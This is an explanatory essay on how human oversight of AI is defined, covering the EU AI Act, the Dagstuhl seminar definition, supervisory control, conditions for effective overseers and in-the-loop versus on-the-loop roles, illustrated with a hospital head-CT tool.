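# Defining Human Oversight of AI: Monitoring and Intervention at Runtime, and How It Differs from Other Safeguards

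## What a definition of human oversight has to settle

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and can change what it does or what follows from its output. A standard example is an operator in a control room who can halt a driverless car. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the first major law on AI, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules. Companies also promise oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) lists the "human in the loop" among developers' most popular answers to worries about automated decisions, and argues that too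 few people have examined what the promise means.

Researchers disagree about what human oversight means. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report an influential definition from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines oversight as monitoring and intervention by humans, typically while the system runs, with the aim of reducing risk sufficiently. Other writers also count designing the system, auditing its past operation, or governing the organisation that uses it as oversight.

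### Why the wording matters

An organisation that must provide oversight and the inspector who checks it both need to know which activities count. Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways of checking, a checklist and an experiment. With a checklist, the inspector asks whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer has had training, and whether anyone has warned the overseer about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is quick and cheap, but an arrangement could pass every item even if its overseers never caught a mistake. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record how many faulty outputs they detect and whether they override the right ones. This measures whether oversight works, but it takes money and expertise, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled whether to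 repeat it after each software update or change of staff.

Johann Laux, who leads a research project on the law of oversight, gave a simple example of the problem in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. He said he could hand a colleague two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick the box for "instructed well". He would have to test the colleague afterwards to find out whether the instructions had any effect.

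Both methods depend on a prior definition, which determines the activities on a checklist and the measure of success in an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices in hindsight. Providers and users of AI, especially small businesses, would also remain unsure whether they comply. A loose definition also affects the public. Laux cites studies in which people trusted an AI system more once they heard that a human was in the loop, but that trust is misplaced if the human doesn't catch the system's errors.

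European and international standards bodies are writing the missing standards. Laux said in the podcast that the international standard on oversight was not near completion, and that the lack of standards was why a delay to the Act's oversight rules was planned. The European Parliament adopted a package of amendments in June 2026. Raposo (2026) judges in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the package did little except buy time. The Act now applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026.

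### Risk and the phases of a system's life

Most definitions of oversight mention risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. An overseer can reduce either. If a program misses a bleed on a brain scan, a doctor who notices before the patient goes home may prevent the harm, while a doctor who notices six hours later can only limit its severity. Any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm is a safeguard. Oversight is one safeguard, and better training data is another, which takes effect before anyone at the hospital uses the program. The risk that remains after other safeguards are in place is called residual risk.

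Safeguards act at different phases of a system's life. At design time, people specify, build, train and test the system. At deployment, an organisation puts it into use. At runtime, the system takes inputs and produces outputs or actions. At inspection time, people examine its past operation, for example in an audit or log review.

Two organisations usually share these phases. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the deployer goes through its own rounds of design, use and inspection within the provider's runtime, which lasts from first deployment until the system is retired. A hospital that reviews a month of results and then changes an alarm threshold has gone from inspection back to design, although for the provider the system has been in runtime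 throughout. A definition of oversight based on runtime therefore has to specify whether it means the provider's runtime or the deployer's.

Two further terms describe a person's relation to an automated process. A human in the loop is someone whose contribution the process needs to produce its result, such as a doctor who must sign each report before it goes out. A human on the loop is someone who can correct or stop a process that otherwise runs on its own. Usage is often looser. Baum and Laux note that computer scientists apply "in the loop" both to an annotator who supplies labels whenever a learning system requests them and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

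### A hospital tool and the people around it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, describes a hospital that uses an AI tool to read head CT scans. The tool marks each scan as showing or not showing an acute haemorrhage, a fresh bleed inside the skull, by highlighting suspect regions and giving a probability score. The framework lists a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment as the main risks. The case involves a radiologist, a senior radiologist and a safety officer. If we add the tool's developer and an external auditor, five people have some claim to be overseeing the tool.

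| Person | What the person does | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds and tests the tool; later studies its performance over many scans and may retrain it | Design time and inspection time |
| Radiologist | Reviews the tool's marks, interprets the images and decides on treatment, often within minutes | Runtime |
| Senior radiologist | Audits decisions and looks for faulty diagnoses | Runtime or inspection time |
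| Safety officer | Watches for drift, a change in the tool's accuracy over time | Mostly inspection time |
| External auditor | Checks the hospital's records and procedures from outside | Inspection time |

It is hard to say whether the radiologist who uses the AI counts as an overseer. Gaube and colleagues class the radiologist as someone doing the task, and assign oversight to the senior radiologist and the safety officer. Yet elsewhere in the same paper, their example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, speaking on the law at the Dagstuhl seminar, said that overseers under the AI Act can be employees who use the system for their own work. If the radiologist counts, the hospital may already employ its overseer. Otherwise it has to appoint someone else, as it must in any case if it automates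 the sorting of scans so fully that no radiologist looks at each one.

The developer and the auditor raise a different difficulty, because neither can correct a diagnosis as it is made. If the developer notices drift and retrains the tool, that may prevent next month's errors, but the new version comes too late for a patient whose scan the tool misread this morning. The auditor may discover that the senior radiologist has no time to review anything, which is valuable to know, but the auditor has no power to overrule a diagnosis.

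### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Engineers faced similar questions in power stations and cockpits long before hospitals bought AI tools. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied them as questions of supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, with a computer in the place of the subordinates. A supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the supervisor has to be involved depends on how intelligent the subordinates are.

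The supervisor's work runs through a cycle of five functions, each of which has a counterpart in the CT case:

- Plan: decide what the automation should do. The hospital decides which scans go through the tool.
- Teach (the 1984 report has "instruct"): program the plan into the computer. Someone sets the score above which the tool marks a scan.
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
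- Intervene: break into the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency. A doctor overrules a mark, or the hospital switches the tool off.
- Learn: draw lessons from experience for the next plan.

The supervisor alternates between monitoring and adjusting at very short intervals, returns from intervening to instructing at longer ones, and uses what they have learned in planning at the longest. A six-function version of the list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing between monitoring and intervening, because a supervisor who sees that something is wrong still has to work out what the problem is.

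Of the five functions on this list, the Dagstuhl definition keeps only monitoring and intervening. Much of the current disagreement is about whether planning, teaching and learning are also part of oversight. Sheridan and Hennessy could treat all five as one supervisor's cycle, but the work around the CT tool is divided among people in a software company, a hospital and an auditing firm.

Sheridan and Hennessy report that experts at the time believed a person was still needed because people handled nonroutine situations far better than any computer, partly because nobody could write down the criteria and equations a computer would need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already identified a problem with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with whatever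 the designer could not automate. Two tasks typically remain, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Automation undermines the operator's ability to take over. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may make the process oscillate when trying to steady it. Operators also lose their knowledge of the process and their sense of its current state. Manual operators used to build up that sense by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than average.

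Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from around 1950 in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source where very little happened. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, and someone has to notice if it fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that operators are asked to check the decisions of a system that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They cannot follow those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

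Her remedies included short periods of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and computers that make decisions in ways and at a pace people can follow, even if this makes them less efficient. She suggested that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and flight decks, and her argument only partly applies to the hospital. A radiologist who interprets every scan stays in practice and has plenty to look at. The senior radiologist who samples the output of a tool that is nearly always right is much more like the operator she describes. Both radiologists have to check a machine that may be better at the task than they are.

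### Four questions

Definitions of oversight differ on when it happens, who or what performs it, what it is for, and whether it must succeed to count.

The Dagstuhl definition places oversight mainly at runtime, though the word "typically" leaves room for oversight at other times. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop in which people take part to requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. If a definition of oversight covered all these stages, the developer of the CT tool would count as an overseer even before the tool was used on patients.

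Sources disagree on whether overseers must be specialists or can be members of the general public. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) expects them to be subject-matter experts or people trained to detect AI failures. But AI agents, which pursue a goal through many actions with little step-by-step instruction, ask ordinary users to approve what they do, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. The Dagstuhl participants also differed. Motahhare Eslami described users who investigate and publicise the failures of algorithms as performing "everyday oversight", while the organisers' summary excludes patients who use a mental health chatbot from the oversight personnel. Software can also do part of the watching, for instance by alerting the senior radiologist to a possible misdiagnosis, so someone has to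 decide how much of the work it can take over before the oversight stops being human.

Lauber-Rönsberg listed risk mitigation, trustworthiness, human agency and autonomy, human-centred AI, and accountability as purposes of human oversight. Oversight can serve one of these purposes without serving another. For example, an auditor who establishes which decision led to a patient's death serves accountability but does not reduce the risk to that patient.

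Whether oversight must succeed to count as oversight is perhaps the least obvious of the four. Suppose the senior radiologist reviews fifty scans attentively but overlooks the one that the tool got wrong. The Dagstuhl group that worked on the definition would call this oversight, since the doctor monitored with the aim of reducing risk, but would call it effective only if the risk fell sufficiently. If the doctor instead approved all fifty out of routine, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) holds that this rubber-stamping would not be oversight at all. After an accident, the hospital would have to know whether the doctor had been attentive, because an attentive overseer who missed an error may need better tools or more time, while a hospital whose doctor only rubber-stamped the results still has to find an overseer.

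## The view that oversight is monitoring and intervening while a system runs

The Dagstuhl definition came out of Seminar 25272, which brought 29 researchers to Schloss Dagstuhl from 29 June to 4 July 2025. They worked in artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law, mostly at European universities, though one came from Microsoft and another from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. According to the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, six of them formed a working group on what human oversight means. Sarah Sterz, Johann Laux and Kevin Baum belonged to it, as did Tim Schrills, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg and Langer himself. Much of the group's theory comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which Sterz wrote with Hermanns, Baum, Langer, Lauber-Rönsberg and others, and which set out conditions for effective oversight.

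The report defines oversight in two slightly different ways. According to the working group, people oversee an AI-supported task when they monitor it and intervene in it "with the explicit aim of mitigating risks", and their oversight is effective only if it reduces those risks sufficiently. In their summary, the seminar's five organisers, including Langer, defined oversight as an activity in which people "monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks (typically at runtime)" with the aim of mitigating risks sufficiently. The working group did not mention runtime in its definition.

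### The definition clause by clause

The overseer has to be a person, although software can help. Gaube and colleagues, who restate the definition in their framework, allow for technological support such as an automatic warning when a key measure goes out of bounds. They also require oversight to be deliberate, so an organisation must designate and train its overseers. If a nurse without that role happens to notice an odd result and calls a doctor, this may save a patient, but Gaube and colleagues would count it as luck rather than oversight. The Dagstuhl wording does not require oversight to be deliberate. Who is suitable as an overseer depends on the work. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues suggest that overseers of autonomous vehicles may need sustained vigilance, while overseers of hiring or credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning.

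The word "activity" ties oversight to what people do. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) instead defines oversight as a capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene when required. A hospital has the capacity without the activity if it has a stop button, a dashboard and a qualified doctor who never looks at either. The AI Act uses both ideas. Article 14 obliges the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider can therefore meet all its legal obligations even if nobody oversees the system.

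Monitoring need not be continuous. Lauber-Rönsberg told the seminar that overseers may check every output or only selected samples. Langer and colleagues report that a working group on autonomous driving described a remote overseer who is responsible for a fleet of vehicles but does other work until one of them escalates a critical situation. The vehicle makes time-critical decisions itself, while the overseer mostly chooses routes, contacts a task force or puts a vehicle into a safe state. The group called this oversight, so "monitoring" has to include waiting for an alarm. This is a weak sense of the word, because an overseer who relies on the alarm will not learn of a problem that the vehicle fails to detect.

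Interventions range from overriding a single output to halting the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adds changing the system's inputs and delegating the intervention, so a senior radiologist who asks a colleague to correct a report has intervened. Taken literally, "monitor and intervene" requires overseers to do both. But if the radiologist reviews a hundred correct results and changes none of them, it would be odd to conclude that there was no oversight. Baum and Laux explain that this monitoring still serves a purpose because the radiologist would have stopped a defective result, even though the hundred correct ones were unaffected. The definition makes better sense if it requires overseers to be ready to intervene, whether or not they ever have to.

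On this definition, people oversee an AI-supported task, which is broader than an AI system. In the hospital, the task is to find bleeds on head scans so that patients get the right treatment. Gaube and colleagues count the people who use the tool and the rules they work under as part of the task. If junior doctors have started to skip scans that the tool leaves unmarked, the senior radiologist has a problem to correct. A definition limited to the system could miss this problem, because the tool may be working as its developer intended.

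The phrase "typically at runtime" is looser than the AI Act, which Lauber-Rönsberg told the seminar requires oversight while the system is in use. The European Commission's web page *Article 14*, which gives the law as amended up to July 2026, still summarises the duty as oversight during operation. The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to an unofficial online edition also titled *Article 14*. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* accepts that people can also oversee at design time or inspection time, but concentrates on runtime because policies and legislation increasingly require it. Gaube and colleagues drop the phrase and refer to risks "in the use of an AI system", which leaves room for slower reviews at other layers of an organisation.

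The last clause gives the purpose, and the two Dagstuhl wordings can lead to different results. If a hospital has a doctor check one scan in ten thousand, knowing that this will catch almost nothing, the working group could call this ineffective oversight. It is doubtful that the check counts as oversight at all under the organisers' wording, since nobody is aiming at sufficient mitigation. The seminar's legal working group pointed out that how much mitigation is sufficient is a normative judgement.

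### Errors, malfunctions and inadequate outputs

The organisers list three things for overseers to detect, namely errors, system malfunctions and inadequate outputs, but they do not define them. The failures that Gaube and colleagues describe in the head CT case are varied enough to tell them apart:

- An error is an output that is wrong about the facts. The tool leaves a real bleed unmarked, or mistakes a harmless calcification for a bleed.
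- A malfunction is a failure of the system to operate as intended. A scan never reaches the server on which the tool runs, so the tool produces no result.
- An inadequate output is unfit for its purpose, even if it is accurate as far as it goes. The tool rightly reports a bleed but highlights the wrong region, or drafts a report that omits a dangerous shift of the brain to one side.

Inadequate outputs also include unfair ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* gives discriminatory outputs as its example of inadequacy. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish the risks of inaccurate outputs from ethical concerns such as unfair outputs, but these categories overlap. If the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another, each miss is an error and the pattern is unfair.

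Overseers need different knowledge to detect each of these. To find an error, the doctor has to read the scan. A malfunction may be harder for the doctor to notice. If the worklist only flags suspected bleeds, a scan that never reached the tool looks just like one the tool cleared, and an IT technician may notice the problem first. To recognise an inadequate output, the doctor needs a standard of adequacy, such as a reporting guideline or a rule against discrimination. Even then, a doctor who looks at one patient at a time may not see a pattern across patients.

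### Detection without intervention

Taken literally, the organisers' further claim that mitigating risks "means detecting errors, system malfunctions, or inadequate outputs" is wrong, because detection alone does not reduce risk. If the senior radiologist spots a bleed that the tool missed but does nothing, the patient still goes home untreated, and neither the probability nor the severity of the harm has changed. Sterz and colleagues similarly write that a mere observer could only watch a risk materialise.

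Watchful overseers reduce risk even when they leave every output alone, but only because they would step in if something went wrong. If the hospital took away their power to change anything, their watching would no longer protect anyone. Telling a colleague about the missed bleed can also save the patient, but escalation is itself a form of intervention.

Detecting an error is not always necessary either. Gaube and colleagues expect such tools to underperform in some cases, including on scans taken after brain surgery. A hospital that stops using the tool for these patients lowers the risk without finding a wrong result. But a doctor who mistakes a correct result for an error and overrides it creates a new risk.

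The organisers probably meant something less literal. In the abstract of the same report, Langer and colleagues expect oversight personnel to detect malfunctions or violations of fundamental rights "and intervene accordingly". Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, and do not equate mitigation with detection. It would be more accurate to define mitigation as reducing the likelihood or severity of harm, and treat detection as a step that usually comes before it.

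### The case for runtime

Some errors appear only in use. Developers can test the CT tool only on the scans they have. The hospital may later buy a different scanner, change its imaging protocol or admit a different mix of patients, and any of these changes can make the tool less accurate. Patients also move during scans, and some images are of poor quality. Gaube and colleagues list all of these as known limitations, along with security attacks that are difficult to detect. Developers can anticipate many of these problems but cannot know which patients they will affect.

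People can also judge individual cases. The tool works from the images and at most a little clinical information, while the radiologist can also consider the patient's symptoms, history and earlier scans. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux gave the example of a system that predicts whether someone will commit a crime and may assign a higher or lower risk because of their neighbourhood. Even if the neighbourhood is statistically informative, a human reviewer may consider it unfair to use it against this individual. Sterz and colleagues call it a hope that people are better at judging unusual cases and applying social norms, and they report that the evidence on human oversight as a whole is mixed.

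Finally, oversight can catch what earlier measures missed. The AI Act also imposes requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to address risks, particularly residual ones that "persist despite the application of other requirements" (reprinted in Langer and colleagues' paper on compliance testing). The Dagstuhl working group accordingly saw oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation. It is last because the overseer acts after the tool has produced its result and before the result harms anyone.

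In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, calls oversight only one layer of protection, though potentially the final one, and warns against relying on overseers to stop every risk that gets past the others. The working group also stressed that oversight depends heavily on other safeguards. If the hospital stops screening out blurred scans before they reach the tool, the senior radiologist's job becomes harder because there are more errors to find, although nothing about the oversight itself has changed.

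The case for defining oversight as a runtime activity is weakest where no single output reveals the harm. The seminar's working group on hiring distinguished risks to an individual applicant from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination. According to Langer and colleagues' summary, the group's list of interventions included alerting a decision maker, redoing a task, retraining the model and redesigning the system. Retraining and redesign take place largely outside the deployer's runtime.

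### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A hospital can assign someone to oversee a system while it runs and still gain nothing from it. Sterz and colleagues therefore ask what an overseer needs for oversight to achieve its objective, which they take to be mainly risk mitigation. A person can usually avert a risk reliably only if some action would avert it and the person is able to perform that action, knows about both the risk and the action, and wants to avert the risk. From this they derive four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the CT case, any one of these can be missing while the other three are met.

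Causal power is the power to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. How much the overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only have to disregard its recommendations and report problems to the provider. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, give no causal power. For example, a radiologist who reviews the hospital's scans from another city notices the missed bleed, is wide awake and wants to help. This doctor lacks only causal power, because they have read-only access to the reports and can only send messages to an inbox that nobody reads.

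Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would lead to. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the objective. A rested and conscientious senior radiologist with the authority to overrule any result still lacks epistemic access if the screen shows only the tool's verdict and probability score, without the images. If the tool gives a patient with a bleed a score of 3 per cent, the radiologist cannot distinguish this patient from all the healthy ones with low scores.

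Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Someone who slams the stop button by reflex, just before a robot injures a worker, still has self-control on this account. Cases in which only self-control is missing are hard to construct, because tired doctors tend to overlook the bleed and so lose epistemic access too. One such case would be a doctor at the end of a very long shift who sees the bleed, knows how to correct the report and decides to do so, but then falls asleep at the desk.

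An overseer has fitting intentions if they intend to mitigate risks while giving due weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions tool and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Less malicious motives can be just as dangerous. A senior radiologist who has full authority and clearly sees the missed bleed might still leave the report uncorrected because every correction requires a written justification and the shift is nearly over.

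Competence mostly helps an overseer meet the four conditions, rather than being a fifth, because a competent doctor is more likely to know what to do and to be able to do it. All four conditions are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues say they deliberately chose vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" because different settings need different levels of knowledge and control. That is reasonable in a general theory, but an inspector still has to decide how much knowledge and control is enough in a particular hospital.

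Article 14 covers most of these conditions. An overseer must be able to disregard an output or stop the system, which corresponds to causal power and self-control. The overseer must also be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output, which corresponds to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find little about intentions in the law, because it deals mainly with conduct, though they note that its penalties give people a strong incentive to comply. They also criticise the article for mentioning the system's output but never its input. The doctor who sees scores without images, for example, can interpret a score correctly and still have no means of checking it.

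The Dagstuhl working group kept the four conditions as factors that shape effectiveness, but it judged effectiveness by the result, a sufficient reduction in risk. For Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. Oversight can therefore meet one standard but not the other. If the tool makes no mistakes for a month, an overseer who meets every condition prevents no harm. If the provider releases a better version, the risk falls even in a hospital whose overseer is asleep. An experiment that counts how many errors overseers catch is closer to the working group's standard, while a review of the overseer's authority, information and working hours is closer to that of Sterz and colleagues.

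### Enablers

The working group held that training, design and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, but enablers that oversight needs to be effective. A hospital that trains its staff and buys a dashboard, but assigns nobody to watch the tool, has enablers without oversight. An untrained doctor who watches the tool on a poor screen is overseeing it, but probably not effectively.

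In the 2024 paper, Sterz and colleagues explain in more detail how such factors work. They list 16 "facilitators and inhibitors", which belong to the technical design, the individual overseer or the environment, and link each to the conditions it usually affects. The table shows some of them.

| Factor | Usual effect on the overseer |
|---|---|
| Intervention options, such as a stop button | Increase causal power |
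| An understandable system, for example one that explains its outputs | Increases epistemic access |
| Training | Can improve all four conditions |
| Exhaustion | Weakens epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions |
| Time pressure | Weakens causal power and epistemic access |
| Role conflicts | Weaken fitting intentions |
| Accountability | Supports epistemic access and self-control; can strengthen or weaken fitting intentions |

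Accountability can help or hinder oversight. Overseers who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but they may also avoid overriding the system if they have to file a report each time. Role conflicts can also arise, for example when a human resources manager has to invite only the best candidates while also preventing unfairness in the selection.

An organisation can use such a list to choose the right remedy. The doctor who sees only scores needs access to the images, and the remote radiologist needs permission to edit reports, so more training would not help either of them. "Necessary" seems too strong for some of the individual enablers, since a very experienced radiologist might oversee the tool well without special training. Sterz and colleagues more cautiously expect facilitators to promote effective oversight, and they acknowledge that some of the links in their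 table depend on context or need considerable empirical research.

### Effectiveness and moral responsibility

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control also appear in philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. Drawing on these accounts, Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for something if and only if the person has the power to affect it, sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, and self-control. An effective overseer has to meet the same three conditions and also have fitting intentions. By substituting one definition into the other, they arrive at a formula:

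Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The formula distinguishes overseers who could not have done better from those who could. The remote radiologist with read-only access was ineffective but not responsible for the missed bleed, while the doctor who wanted to avoid paperwork was just as ineffective and fully responsible. Several people can also share responsibility. If a hospital manager knew that nobody read the radiologist's messages and could have changed this, the manager may be responsible even though the radiologist is not.

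People do not always assign blame this way. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux cited Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human absorbs the blame to protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Laux gave the example of two Boeing crashes in which people first blamed the pilots, until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down and the pilots never had a chance. Under the formula, the pilots lacked causal power, so they were neither effective nor responsible.

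*Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for the link. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had a choice. This fits the causal and epistemic conditions for responsibility. However, the finding is about how people perceived their position, and an overseer can feel powerless even with a working stop button.

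Negligence is harder to fit into the formula. Suppose a doctor never opened the manual, so does not know that the tool performs badly after brain surgery. Under the formula, the doctor knows too little to be responsible when the tool misses a bleed, yet most people would blame the doctor. Defenders of the formula could reply that the doctor was responsible earlier, for choosing not to read the manual. This seems right, but it means investigators cannot settle who was to blame by looking only at the moment of the accident. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account of responsibility as a blueprint for the law.

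### How the 2025 wording departs from the 2024 one

Although largely the same people were involved, the definition of oversight changed considerably between the 2024 paper and the seminar.

| | Sterz and colleagues, 2024 | Dagstuhl seminar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system | Monitoring and intervening |
| Object | A system, including its operations and effects | AI-supported tasks |
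| Timing | Influence throughout the system's lifecycle | Typically at runtime |
| Monitoring of system performance | A separate task, outside oversight | Not excluded; monitoring is part of oversight |
| Purpose | None in the definition itself | Mitigating risks |

The two wordings may conflict less on monitoring than they seem to. In 2024 Sterz and colleagues allowed that an overseer might also monitor system performance or make engineering decisions, but held that these tasks are not part of human oversight. In 2025 monitoring became half of the definition. Nobody can supervise a system without observing it, so the 2024 exclusion presumably concerns technical tracking of the system as a whole, such as the safety officer's watch for drift, rather than the senior radiologist's review of results. On this reading, the safety officer was not an overseer under the 2024 wording but could be one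 under the 2025 wording, if the officer can act on the figures and "typically" is read loosely enough to cover weekly or monthly reviews.

The 2024 definition is broader about when oversight can happen. Its examples of influence are intervening during execution, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting parameters to improve results. Suppose the hospital finds that the tool has missed several bleeds in a month and lowers the score at which the tool marks a scan. This is oversight under the 2024 definition, but at best an atypical case under the 2025 one. The 2024 boundary is hard to apply, however, because the new threshold could be either an adjusted parameter or an engineering decision.

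The explicit purpose in the 2025 wording affects the fourth condition, fitting intentions. Under the 2024 account, the racist who oversees the admissions tool is an ineffective overseer. If overseers must aim to mitigate risks, the racist is not overseeing the tool at all, and fitting intentions become part of the definition of oversight. Yet the working group still lists them among the factors that make oversight effective. The definition and the list are consistent if the aim belongs to the arrangement the university set up and the intentions belong to the person who works in it, but the group's summary does not make this distinction.

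Sterz and colleagues acknowledged that their paper concentrated on effectiveness and was less helpful for deciding whether something is human oversight. Their definition was still in use in October 2026, when *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* described oversight as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence the system. Because of the word "typically", this older definition can include the remote radiologist with read-only access as an ineffective overseer. Under the Dagstuhl definition, that doctor monitors the tool but cannot intervene, and so does only one of the two things that make up oversight.

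## The view that an overseer stands outside the decision process

The radiologist with read-only access has too little influence on the result to meet the Dagstuhl definition. Baum and Laux argue that a person can also be too closely involved to count as an overseer. If a hospital sends out reports only after a radiologist signs them, the signature is part of how the hospital produces reports, so they would not count signing as oversight.

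Baum and Laux classify human involvement by the causal role it plays in a decision. They present this classification as a proposal for how several disciplines could use the terms, not as an interpretation of the AI Act, although the Act is their main example.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux sharpen the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" and add the overseer as a third role, each relative to a particular decision process. In plain words:

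- A person is in the loop if the process has no way of producing a decision without that person's contribution.
- A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override the decision, or to change the process itself.
- A person is an overseer if they are systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the process consciously and to intervene when necessary, in order to reduce the risks from AI substantially.

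"By default" means what happens if nobody outside the process steps in. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, which has to open before anything can pass, and call this role constitutive. They compare the person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that would run without it, and call this role corrective. A job title doesn't put someone in either role. The radiologist with read-only access is neither in the loop nor on it, even if the hospital lists them as its AI overseer.

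When a person on the loop intervenes, they become necessary for that one result, since the corrected report would not exist without them. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish the process from its individual outcomes. Every outcome depends on the person in the loop, but an outcome depends on the person on the loop only if that person changed it.

Some processes fit neither definition. Suppose the CT tool reports clear-cut scans by itself but holds doubtful ones until a radiologist has looked at them. The radiologist is not in the loop, because some reports go out without review, and not on the loop, because others don't go out unless the radiologist reviews them. To apply the definitions, we have to split the work into two processes, one for each kind of scan.

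*Metis AI* (2026) uses the same words differently. In that paper, a "human in the loop" reviews what the AI has already done, which the paper calls a supervisory role, and "constitutive" describes a person who performs the task with the AI's support.

### Why an overseer would have to be on the loop

Baum and Laux conclude that a person who oversees a process is, in that capacity, on the loop. They call this a lemma, and we can reconstruct the reasoning in three steps:

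1. Overseeing a process requires the ability to intervene in it.
2. To intervene is to prevent, change or override something that would otherwise have gone ahead.
3. If a process cannot produce a decision without a person's contribution, nothing would have gone ahead without it, so making or withholding that contribution is not an intervention.

The lemma depends on the narrow sense of "intervene" in the second step. Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer does not by itself rule out a gate. A radiologist who must sign every report could be well prepared, read each scan attentively and refuse to sign the bad reports, which seems to satisfy the definition. Baum and Laux exclude this radiologist by adding that oversight is external to the decision chain "by definition".

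Proponents of this view exclude people in the loop from oversight mainly because of rubber-stamping. Someone who has to click "approve" on every output is in the loop however little attention they pay. Being in the loop therefore does not guarantee oversight, but neither does being on the loop, since a person who has fallen asleep next to a stop button is still on the loop. The possibility of rubber-stamping does not show that a conscientious gatekeeper fails to oversee.

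### Sign-off, veto and watching

Mandatory sign-off and a veto window can look almost the same on a doctor's screen, but the first is a gate and the second is a switch. Under mandatory sign-off, a report goes out only once the radiologist approves it. With a veto window, it goes out after, say, ten minutes unless the radiologist blocks it. These arrangements correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Baum and Laux object that such a scale measures how much a system automates, while the person's causal role changes completely between the two levels. The radiologist is in the loop under sign-off but on the loop with a veto window. Pressing "confirm" during the ten minutes does not change that, because the report would have gone out anyway.

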